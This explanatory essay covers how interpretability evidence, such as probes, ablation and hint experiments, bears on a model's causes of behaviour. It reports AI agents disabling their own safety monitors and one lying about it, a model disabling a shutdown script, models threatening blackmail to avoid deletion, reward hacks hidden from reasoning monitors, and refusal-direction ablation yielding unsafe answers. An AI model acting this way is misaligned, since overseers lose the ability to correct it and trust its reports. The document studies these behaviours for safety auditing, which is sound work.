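# Observation and causation in AI interpretability: what diagnostic signals show about a model's mechanisms

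## Signals, causes and mechanisms in a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how those computations lead to its behaviour. AI developers and outside auditors use it alongside behavioural tests to judge whether a model is safe to deploy. Much of their evidence consists of diagnostic signals, meaning anything they measure from a model's outputs or internal states and take to indicate a safety-relevant property. Examples include a suspicious sentence in the model's reasoning and a high score on a "deception" detector. Even an accurate signal may not show what causes the behaviour, and finding the cause requires a different kind of evidence.

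Suppose two AI models, each working as a coding agent, delete the code that monitors them. One was trying to speed up a slow program and mistook the monitoring code for unnecessary code, while the other deleted it to avoid oversight. The logs show the same deletion in both cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on investigating such incidents, uses a case like this to argue that the right fix depends on the cause. For the confused model, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model intent on subverting oversight would get around the filter, so its developer would need stronger and more expensive protections. The post defines a mistake as harm a system causes without realising it, and misalignment as a bad action the system takes knowing that it violates the user's intent. The two are hard to distinguish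 because "behavior underdetermines motivation", meaning that many motives are compatible with one action.

In October 2026, OpenAI could describe how two of its AI agents had disabled their safety monitors but could not yet explain why. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, which had earlier been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Even with this information about the agents' actions and some of their reasoning, OpenAI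 had not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, which its designers arrange in layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which training fixes in advance. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that the parts of the network read from and write to.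 If h_ℓ stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (what the layer's attention heads write) + (what its MLP writes).

Attention heads mostly move information from one token to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vector for the input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Investigators can therefore split the stream into contributions from individual components (heads, MLPs and other working parts).

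Individual units, or neurons, frequently respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, as Barez and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons. A vector of several thousand activations is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of change across many activations. If φ is a direction of length one that corresponds to some concept, the dot product φ·h measures how far the activation vector h lies along it. The idea that many concepts correspond to directions is a working hypothesis. It has a good deal of support, including from steering experiments, but it also has known counterexamples.

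A mechanism consists of the parts of a model and the interactions between them that produce a behaviour. A circuit is a specific proposal about a mechanism, namely that a particular set of components and connections carries out a given computation.

Investigators mostly use four tools to study activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. If it succeeds, the property is decodable at that place in the network, whether or not the network uses it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component or direction, for instance by setting it to zero, to see whether behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another, such as a run on a harmless wording of the same request. Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. Ablation, patching and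 steering are interventions, deliberate changes made to see what else changes. A probe does not change the run, so it provides observational evidence, which shows correlations.

### Three levels of causal question

Work outside AI has formalized the difference between observing a system and changing it. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The lowest level, association, concerns what we observe. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second level, intervention, concerns what would happen if we changed something, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. The shop can't answer this from old records, because customers would be reacting to the new price, and earlier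 price rises may have happened under different market conditions. The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns how a particular past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have stopped without aspirin. Someone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher ones.

Pearl's notation uses "do" to distinguish the lower two levels. Let h be the activations at some layer of a chat model, and let y be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies. p(y|h) is the probability of refusal among runs in which the activations happen to equal h. p(y|do(h)) is the probability of refusal when an investigator sets the activations to h, regardless of what activations the prompt would have produced.

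*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on matching interpretability claims to causal evidence, analyzes refusal at all three levels. At the level of association, the test is whether p(y|h), the probability of refusal given a layer's activations, differs from p(y), the overall refusal rate. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not establish that the layer computes refusal or even, in the paper's strict usage, that the model represents refusal there.

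To test an interventional claim, the investigator replaces h with a chosen value, leaves the rest of the computation intact and compares the refusal rates before and after. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or what will happen with new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

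The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. An answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other inputs requires a structural model, which specifies how each variable in the system depends on the others.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a vector for each of several chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then ablated this vector at all layers and token positions by replacing each activation h with h − (r·h)r, where r is the vector scaled to length one. This removes the component of h along r. On 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the unaltered models refused, ablation reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the vector made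 the models refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones in activation space, of up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. It found such cones in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, which was to increase refusal in general, including refusal of harmless requests.

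The 2024 experiment still shows that its direction changes refusal, but it was an error to infer that no other direction controls it. Steering would also have been a poor way to discover this error, because steering along distinct directions has nearly the same effect.

### Confounding and identification

The most common reason association misleads about cause is a confounder, a shared cause that makes two things vary together though neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* works through the standard example, a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings on storms, so a low reading predicts a storm, meaning that p(storm | low reading) is greater than p(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand breaks its connection to the pressure and doesn't affect the weather, so p(storm | do(low reading)) equals p(storm).

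Joshi and colleagues point out that a layer's activations can predict refusal without causing it, as a barometer's needle predicts a storm. An earlier layer might encode another concept, such as that the request concerns weapons, which affects both the later activations and the decision to refuse. A probe on the later activations would then predict refusal well, but changing those activations might not affect refusal.

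Identification means showing that the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one answer to a causal question. Without it, the investigator has a set of rival explanations that the evidence cannot separate, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. Interventions are the usual way to shrink that set, but observation sometimes suffices if the investigator knows enough beforehand. Pearl gives the simplest case. If z is the only common cause of x and y, y does not influence x, and the investigator has measured z, then

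p(y|do(x)) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z).

The formula measures how y varies with x among cases that share the same z, then averages the results over the values of z, weighting each value by how common it is. This relies on the assumption that z is the only confounder, which cannot be checked from the data in this case. For some questions no such formula exists, so the effect is not identifiable from the available data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. More generally, two causal models can agree on everything at one of Pearl's levels and still disagree at the next, by a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates.

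### A network with two units

A very small network illustrates these ideas. Its task is to report the result of a fair coin flip, c, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It has two internal units, a and b, and each copies c. The output, y, is computed only from a and is always correct.

An investigator who does not know the wiring trains a probe on b to predict the coin. The probe is 100% accurate. Unit b also predicts the output perfectly, since y is 1 whenever b is 1 and 0 whenever b is 0. A probe on a would score exactly the same, so probing cannot distinguish the unit that the output depends on from the unit that has no influence on it. Interventions can:

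| Intervention | Output | Accuracy in reporting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal to c | 100% |
| Set b to 0 | Equal to c | 100% |
| Set a to 0 | Always 0 | 50% |

Accuracy falls to 50% in the last row because half of all flips land tails, and an output of 0 is still right for those. In Pearl's notation, p(y=1|b=0) is 0, whereas p(y=1|do(b:=0)) is 1/2, the same as with no intervention. The coin is the confounder, since it drives both b and, through a, the output. Joshi and colleagues list the step from "a probe can decode this concept" to "the model computes with it" as a common gap in interpretability claims. In this network, a probe can decode the coin perfectly from b, even though b has no effect on the output.

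Even if we record the coin, we cannot apply the adjustment formula above, because it requires p(y=1|b=0, c=1), the chance of an output of 1 when the coin is heads but b is 0. Since b copies the coin without error, that combination never occurs. A network whose output depended only on b would produce exactly the same observations, so no number of further runs would distinguish the two networks.

If b were a less faithful copy of the coin, wrong at random on one flip in ten, observation would be enough to find the effect of setting b. The output would be 1 in 10% of the runs with b at 0, which still looks like strong dependence on b. But the output would always be 1 in the heads runs and always 0 in the tails runs, whatever the value of b. Averaging the two gives 1/2, the correct interventional answer. Observation is enough here because the errors sometimes make b differ from the coin, which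 would otherwise require an intervention.

The toy example also shows the difference between Pearl's second and third levels. On average, setting a to 0 halves the network's accuracy. On a particular flip that landed heads, setting a to 0 would have made a correct answer wrong, but on one that landed tails it would have changed nothing, because a was already 0. This difference matters to an investigator studying a single incident, and the average hides it.

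The table rules out b as a cause only because we know the wiring is simple. In a larger network, ablating a component that matters can leave behaviour unchanged if a backup component takes over.

### What counts as a cause, and what counts as a mechanism

This way of reasoning rests on the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward has developed in most detail. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intervention must fix X by itself, must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route, and must leave Y's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a drug breaks the second condition if taking a pill in itself helps them recover. Steering can go wrong in a similar way. If an investigator adds a vector so large that the model's text becomes incoherent,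 the refusal rate will change, but for reasons that have little to do with refusal.

A mechanistic explanation must include more than a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. For example, the statement that carbon dioxide warms the Earth is a causal claim. The mechanism includes sunlight that passes through the atmosphere, ground that gives the energy back as infrared radiation, and gases that keep the heat in by absorbing that radiation. In the two-unit network, the mechanism is that the coin sets a, and a sets the output.

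### Why full access does not by itself give a mechanism

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for experiments. Pearl remarks that a researcher cannot rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. Researchers routinely do something very close to this with neural networks. An investigator who has the weights can read every activation, set any of them to a chosen value, and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged, including the random numbers used to select each word. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the meaning of the field's name, draws the same contrast between neural networks and the human brain.

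Reruns also let researchers answer some counterfactual questions, since replaying a jailbroken prompt with one activation altered shows what that alteration would have done. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, because a counterfactual requires deciding which variables stay fixed. They list as an open research question when patching a transformer amounts to computing a counterfactual.

Even with perfect access to a language model, an investigator has billions of numbers and no list of parts. The toy network's a and b came with labels, but in a language model the obvious candidates (neurons, parameters, attention heads) often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes. Someone has to propose units before anyone can test them, and a poor choice can make every later experiment hard to interpret. Investigators cannot avoid this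 problem by testing every combination of components, because even a coarse division into 1,000 components gives 2^1000 possible combinations to ablate, a number with more than 300 digits.

A successful experiment may also explain only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may capture a real causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour, and different circuits can fit the same data. They add that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. An agent that deletes monitoring code does so during a long run in which it reads files, writes out a plan and issues commands, and researchers still find it hard to trace computations across so many steps. If an investigator replayed one of those deletions with a certain component ablated, and the agent left the monitor in place, that would be good evidence that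 the component contributed to the deletion in that setting. The investigator would need further experiments to find out whether it contributed through the agent's effort to speed up the program or through an effort to escape notice.

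## Deciding whether an audit needs a causal claim

How many such experiments an auditor should run depends on what the audit has to establish. An audit can simply count bad runs or explain how training produced them, and more ambitious claims need evidence that takes more work to gather. It therefore makes sense to choose the claim before the methods.

Suppose an auditor gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks and finds that the agent sometimes deletes the code that monitors it. The auditor could make any of the six claims below, which are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest and use invented figures.

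1. The behaviour occurs at some rate. The agent deletes the monitor in 12 of the 1,000 runs, or 1.2%. If the tasks are a random sample of the agent's work, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%.
2. A signal predicts the behaviour. A probe on the agent's activations, read just before it starts to edit files, flags 30 runs. Ten of the 12 deletions are among them.
3. A feature of the situation drives the behaviour. Most of the deletions happened in tasks whose instructions mention a deadline. The auditor runs a new set of tasks twice, with and without the sentence about the deadline, and finds deletion rates of 6% and 1%.
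4. An internal representation carries the effect. The auditor finds a direction in the activations that differs between the two versions of each task. In the deadline runs, the auditor replaces the component along this direction with its value from the matching run without a deadline. Deletions fall from 6% to 2%, which suggests that about four fifths of the deadline's effect passes through the direction.
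5. A named circuit computes the behaviour. Certain attention heads move information about the deadline to the point where the agent plans its edits, and certain MLPs turn it into a higher probability of a delete command. The auditor has to test the connections between these components as well as the components themselves.
6. Part of training produced the behaviour. The developer retrains the model without a set of tasks that rewarded speed, and the new model almost never deletes the monitor, even with a deadline.

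The order is only rough, since a developer could establish the claim about training by retraining the model, without looking inside it. More importantly, observing unaltered runs is enough to support the first two claims, a rate and a prediction, but the other four are causal and usually require an intervention.

Researchers often blur this division when they word their findings. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared what 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers implied with what the methods behind them could establish. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The figure depends on how they ranked common verbs. They treated "encodes" as able to imply a counterfactual claim, but some researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can decode something.

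### The case for prediction

An audit doesn't need a causal claim if it uses a probe only to choose which transcripts to read. In the example above, someone who reads only the 30 flagged runs will find 10 of the 12 deletions and skip 970 transcripts, whether the probe detects a cause of the deletions or something that merely accompanies them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by AI reviewers, automated investigations and human responders.

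Some researchers want practical results to guide interpretability research as a whole. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal that they can attempt on today's models. They recommend then using the simplest method that works.

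The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. For much of 2024, it judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used, but it struggled to tell how much improvements on these measures mattered. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, which turned out to be largely false.

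Pragmatists usually contrast their approach with "ambitious" interpretability, which tries to understand a network fully from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds that each camp is right about something important but also misses something. Auditors can mostly stay out of this debate, because even a well-supported causal claim, such as the one about deadlines, requires far less than a full understanding of the network.

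Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's two main practical aims call for different kinds of claim.

One aim is to monitor models for misalignment that they do not put into words. Lindsey says this is becoming more pressing because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Such a monitor mainly needs to predict misbehaviour. The other aim is to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as cyber exploits directed at real people and systems. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what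 a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decisions, both of which are causal questions.

Observation can sometimes predict behaviour even on new kinds of input. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They made the task ambiguous, so that models could learn different rules. A model might, for instance, compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or it might check that each one closes properly. These two rules give the same answer on many strings but not on ")(", which has one parenthesis of each kind and is still unbalanced. They found that observational tools, applied to the models' attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others), could predict behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. They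 present this as a challenge to the idea that only interventions can explain what a model does. It is a good counterexample, but it comes from a toy task with an ambiguity that the researchers built in, whereas the auditor of a coding agent doesn't know in advance which rules the agent might be following.

### The case for a causal standard

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatic programme. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They too cite a failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar inputs, but conclude that the training data had not determined which features should carry over to new inputs, and that analysing what the data could identify would have made the failure predictable.

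With labelled examples of the new inputs, researchers can discover this kind of failure by testing the probe on them, without any causal theory. The dispute therefore matters most when nobody can get such examples before deployment.

Joshi and colleagues do not demand equally strong evidence for every task. They allow that a yes-or-no classifier can tolerate a lot of ambiguity about what the model's variables really are, and the algebra shows why. Suppose the true variables are h, but an investigator recovers only a scrambled version, h′ = Ah + c, where the invertible matrix A mixes the variables together and c shifts them. Take a probe that computes the score w·h. If we set v = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, then

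v·h′ = w·h + v·c.

The last term is the same for every input, so the investigator can move the threshold to offset it, and the probe will make exactly the same decisions as before. Steering is harder, because changing one coordinate of h′ can change several of the original variables at once. Researchers may need to separate the dimensions that belong to a concept from all the others. Editing a single piece of a model's knowledge requires isolating individual variables.

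In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. They argue that interpretability claims must meet three standards to detect the difference. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning it holds up across runs and under small changes; and predictive, meaning it implies what will happen under new conditions. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Probing does best, with a pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two. The ratings are judgements rather than experimental results.

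Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", which makes the doctor male. Imagine that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers have found a neuron that causes the masculine output. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an objectionable bias. If it responds to men, there is no such bias. Every sentence in the training data fits both explanations, and only new cases, such as female doctors or men in other jobs, can show which is correct.

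This example is also a problem for the causal side. The researchers know that the neuron affects the output but still cannot tell whether the model is biased, because causal evidence about a component does not by itself show what the component represents.

### Four situations in which prediction can fail

A predictive signal may stop working when the inputs change. Suppose the auditor's probe mostly detects deadlines, and does well on the test tasks because most deletions there happen under a deadline. If customers then use the agent to copy code between projects, as in one of the OpenAI incidents, the agent may delete monitors when there is no deadline, and the probe will miss those deletions. Lee and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers identified a refusal feature from a model's activations on chat-formatted text, and the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

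A causal account of the signal can help the developer anticipate such failures, but regularly checking the probe for misses is often less work. The developer can label a random sample of the agent's current runs, including ones the probe did not flag, and measure how many deletions the probe misses. This works for harms that are fairly common and reversible, but it is a poor way to learn about a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

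Training can also break the link between a signal and the behaviour. In the two-unit network described earlier, unit b copies the coin but the output depends only on unit a. Suppose a developer took b for a warning sign and penalised the network whenever b was 1. Training could fix b at 0, which would remove the warning sign and leave the output unchanged. A penalty on a would be harder to get around, since setting a to 0 halves the accuracy. Even so, training could connect the output to b and then fix a at 0, so choosing a signal that is also a cause reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

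In October 2026, Google reported a related problem, an accidental training penalty on a model's written reasoning. Researchers can create the same problem without such a penalty by choosing whichever methods score best on a benchmark. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score extremely well on a benchmark and still fail to detect strategic deception.

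The cause matters most plainly when someone has to choose a fix. Nanda and colleagues describe an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved a series of maths problems at a computer terminal. The researchers told the model that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem, but they left a shutdown script that it could disable. It sometimes did so, even when told "please let us shut you down". This looks like self-preservation, but after reading the model's reasoning, the team formed a simpler hypothesis, that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

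The result is good evidence that unclear priorities drove the behaviour in that setting. It doesn't rule out every other motive, since a model that somewhat prefers to stay on might also obey a sufficiently explicit order. But it suggests an easy fix, and the team reached it without studying the model's internals. It also shows that pragmatic researchers make causal claims when they need them. They disagree with the other camp largely about how much causal evidence to demand before relying on a method.

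A fix that alters the model's internals usually needs stronger evidence. In the translation example, disabling the neuron might reduce the bias if it responds to doctors, but if it responds to men, disabling it could make the model mistranslate sentences that are about men. Lee and colleagues add that interventions on autoencoder features often affect several behaviours at once and have different effects on similar inputs, which makes them unreliable for repairs.

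Concept bottleneck models are a more encouraging example. Researchers train them to predict a set of concepts chosen by experts and then to base their answer on those concepts. In one study of knee X-rays, performance improved significantly after experts corrected the model's concept predictions. Correcting a concept changes the answer because the designers built the model that way. The language models behind coding agents aren't built this way, so an auditor has to establish by experiment that a concept affects the answer.

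The hardest claim to support with a predictive signal is that a danger is absent. Suppose the agent had deleted no monitors in 1,000 test runs. If the true deletion rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. For an agent that performs a million tasks a day, this still allows up to about 3,000 deletions daily. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If the model can detect tests and behaves better in them, the bound doesn't apply to real use.

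A probe that flags nothing is less reassuring than it may seem. The auditor knows how often the probe catches the deletions in the test set, but the concern is forms of misbehaviour that nobody has seen, whose detection rate cannot be measured. Studying mechanisms does not remove this problem, because a model with one harmless circuit may also contain a harmful one. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that errors in the best current tools, together with superposition (the overlapping storage of many concepts in the same neurons), prevent very confident conclusions even if models cannot deliberately disguise their thoughts. It still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

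Developers use several kinds of evidence to support claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that Anthropic's researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment. Each kind of evidence on its own supports a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger claim is reasonable only if the four would not all fail for the same reason. Several of them might fail because of evaluation awareness, and the report lists among its limitations that this may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

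### A decision rule

An auditor can usually decide whether to make a causal claim by naming the action that the finding will justify, then asking whether a rival cause would change that action. If every plausible explanation leads to the same action, prediction is enough. If some explanations lead to different actions, the auditor needs evidence that separates them. For the agent that deletes its monitor, this gives:

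| Proposed action | A rival explanation | Would it change the action? | Claim needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent during an investigation | The agent was confused, not evasive | No | The behaviour occurs at some rate |
| Send flagged runs to a reviewer | The probe detects deadlines, not plans to delete | No, while it still catches deletions in current work | A signal predicts the behaviour |
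| Ban deadlines from instructions | Tasks with deadlines are also harder | Yes | A feature of the situation drives the behaviour |
| Suppress a direction in the deployed model | The direction tracks deadlines but does not affect deletions | Yes | An internal representation carries the effect |
| Remove some tasks from training | Other training data taught the behaviour | Yes | Part of training produced the behaviour |

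No row of the table requires a circuit, because few audit decisions depend on one. A circuit would matter if the developer planned to edit particular components or had to predict the agent's behaviour on inputs that nobody could test. If the proposed action is to release a model on the grounds that a danger is absent, the rival explanation is that the model has a dangerous mechanism the tests never triggered. Such a mechanism would almost always change the decision, so a predictive signal alone is not enough to justify release.

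The rule depends on the auditor's list of rival explanations, which may omit the true cause. It also applies to only one action at a time. For example, an auditor might validate a probe for choosing which runs a reviewer should read, and the developer might later want to penalise high scores on the same probe during training. The earlier validation would not justify the penalty, because the developer would need to know whether it would reduce the deletions or only the scores.

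## Testing a model's stated reasons by changing the prompt

An auditor who can only send prompts and read outputs, with no access to a model's activations or weights, can often still test whether something in the model's situation causes a behaviour. The auditor can observe how often the behaviour occurs, the reasoning the model writes beforehand, and its answers when asked why it acted. Any of these diagnostic signals can suggest the wrong cause.

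Measuring how often a model does something does not show why it does it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, it inserted fake defamatory material about itself into the model's search results, and the model responded by making up results of its own. Although this looked like deception, Anthropic found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Training against such attacks had taught the model to ignore them.

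Follow-up questions are of limited help. One of the two OpenAI agents that disabled their monitors told the programmer that it had not done so. Even a model with no reason to mislead answers after the event, and may give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

Written reasoning is more useful, because the model produces it before acting. Researchers call it faithful to the extent that its steps match the computation that leads to the answer. They can rarely observe that computation directly, so they look for inconsistencies. For example, a model might argue that river A is longer than river B when asked whether it is, but argue that B is longer when the names in the question are swapped. The two answers cannot both be right, so something that the arguments leave out, such as a preference for answering "yes", probably affected at least one of them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild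 Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such contradictions on ordinary benchmark questions. It reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### The hint experiment

Contradictory answers show that the reasoning is missing something without showing what. Researchers can get around this by planting the cause themselves.

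Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A). If the model switches to (A), the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers keep only these cases and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to either of the other two options. If chance switches are spread evenly over the options, about 5 of the 40 were due to chance, which leaves 35 due to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 14 cases, the rate of acknowledgement is 14/35, or 40%, rather than the 14/40, or 35%, calculated without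 correcting for chance.

In one 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a series of worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) on the next question. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues found that models use written reasoning to rationalise answers they derive from superficial cues in the prompt.

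Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on newer models that had such training. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's opinion. Others would be worrying if a model used them secretly, such as leaked code from the program that grades the answers. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the study, reports that the models often didn't mention the hints that swayed them.

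Anthropic later wrote in the reports it publishes with new models that this test had stopped working because recent models hardly ever followed the hints. But when researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 on thirty models, including ten from Anthropic, all of them still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. For example, when a black square that no instruction mentioned appeared next to a wrong answer, it swayed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 24% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the group and rarely acknowledged them, whereas the earlier GPT-5's stated reasons had been fairly faithful.

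All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the method, because researchers can only test a correct hint on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. When that happens, the model appears to have used the hint and concealed it. The researchers asked each of these questions five times without the hint and dropped the ones the model got right at least once, which were about 41% of them. The median gap shrank to 19 points but persisted in every model. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of hints, describes an even larger gap in earlier work on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

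Researchers usually have another AI model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and the percentages depend heavily on which model they use. The 2026 replication used Claude Opus 4.8 as its judge and rated DeepSeek-R1 as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had. With the older Claude 3 Opus as judge, the same transcripts gave a result close to the published figure. Nobody had labelled the transcripts by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right. Many newer models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions. Comparisons between old and new models are therefore less reliable than comparisons between right and wrong hints on one model.

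The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning can omit a cause, but weaker evidence of how often it omits the causes that matter in an audit. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question with almost no reasoning, so it has little need to write anything down. An agent planning a sabotage over many steps may need to write out much more.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning instead of the prompt. *Lie to Me* describes an early example, in which investigators shortened, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. If the answer stays the same after they remove the last half of the reasoning, the model did not need that half to reach the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* notes that models can still reach the correct answer after such changes. Macar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on cases in which models threatened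 to blackmail people who planned to delete them. The models' reasoning included sentences about self-preservation, which seem to state a motive, but these sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Written reasoning can therefore include reasons that had little effect on the behaviour, as well as omit reasons that influenced it.

### When training penalises the reasoning

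Some training makes written reasoning less informative. When developers use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well, models sometimes find reward hacks, which are shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly. A developer may want to penalise these. In October 2026, Google reported an accidental penalty of this kind on written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

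Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, as measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start of training, 11 silent and 89 acknowledged, would have become 126 by the end, 46 silent and 80 acknowledged. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth. Someone who tracked only the words used in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

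Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the decline. The comparison covers only two runs, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

An auditor who wants to rely on a model's written reasoning should ask the developer whether training rewarded or punished the content of that reasoning. If it did, an absence of suspicious sentences is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

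### How to design a prompt experiment

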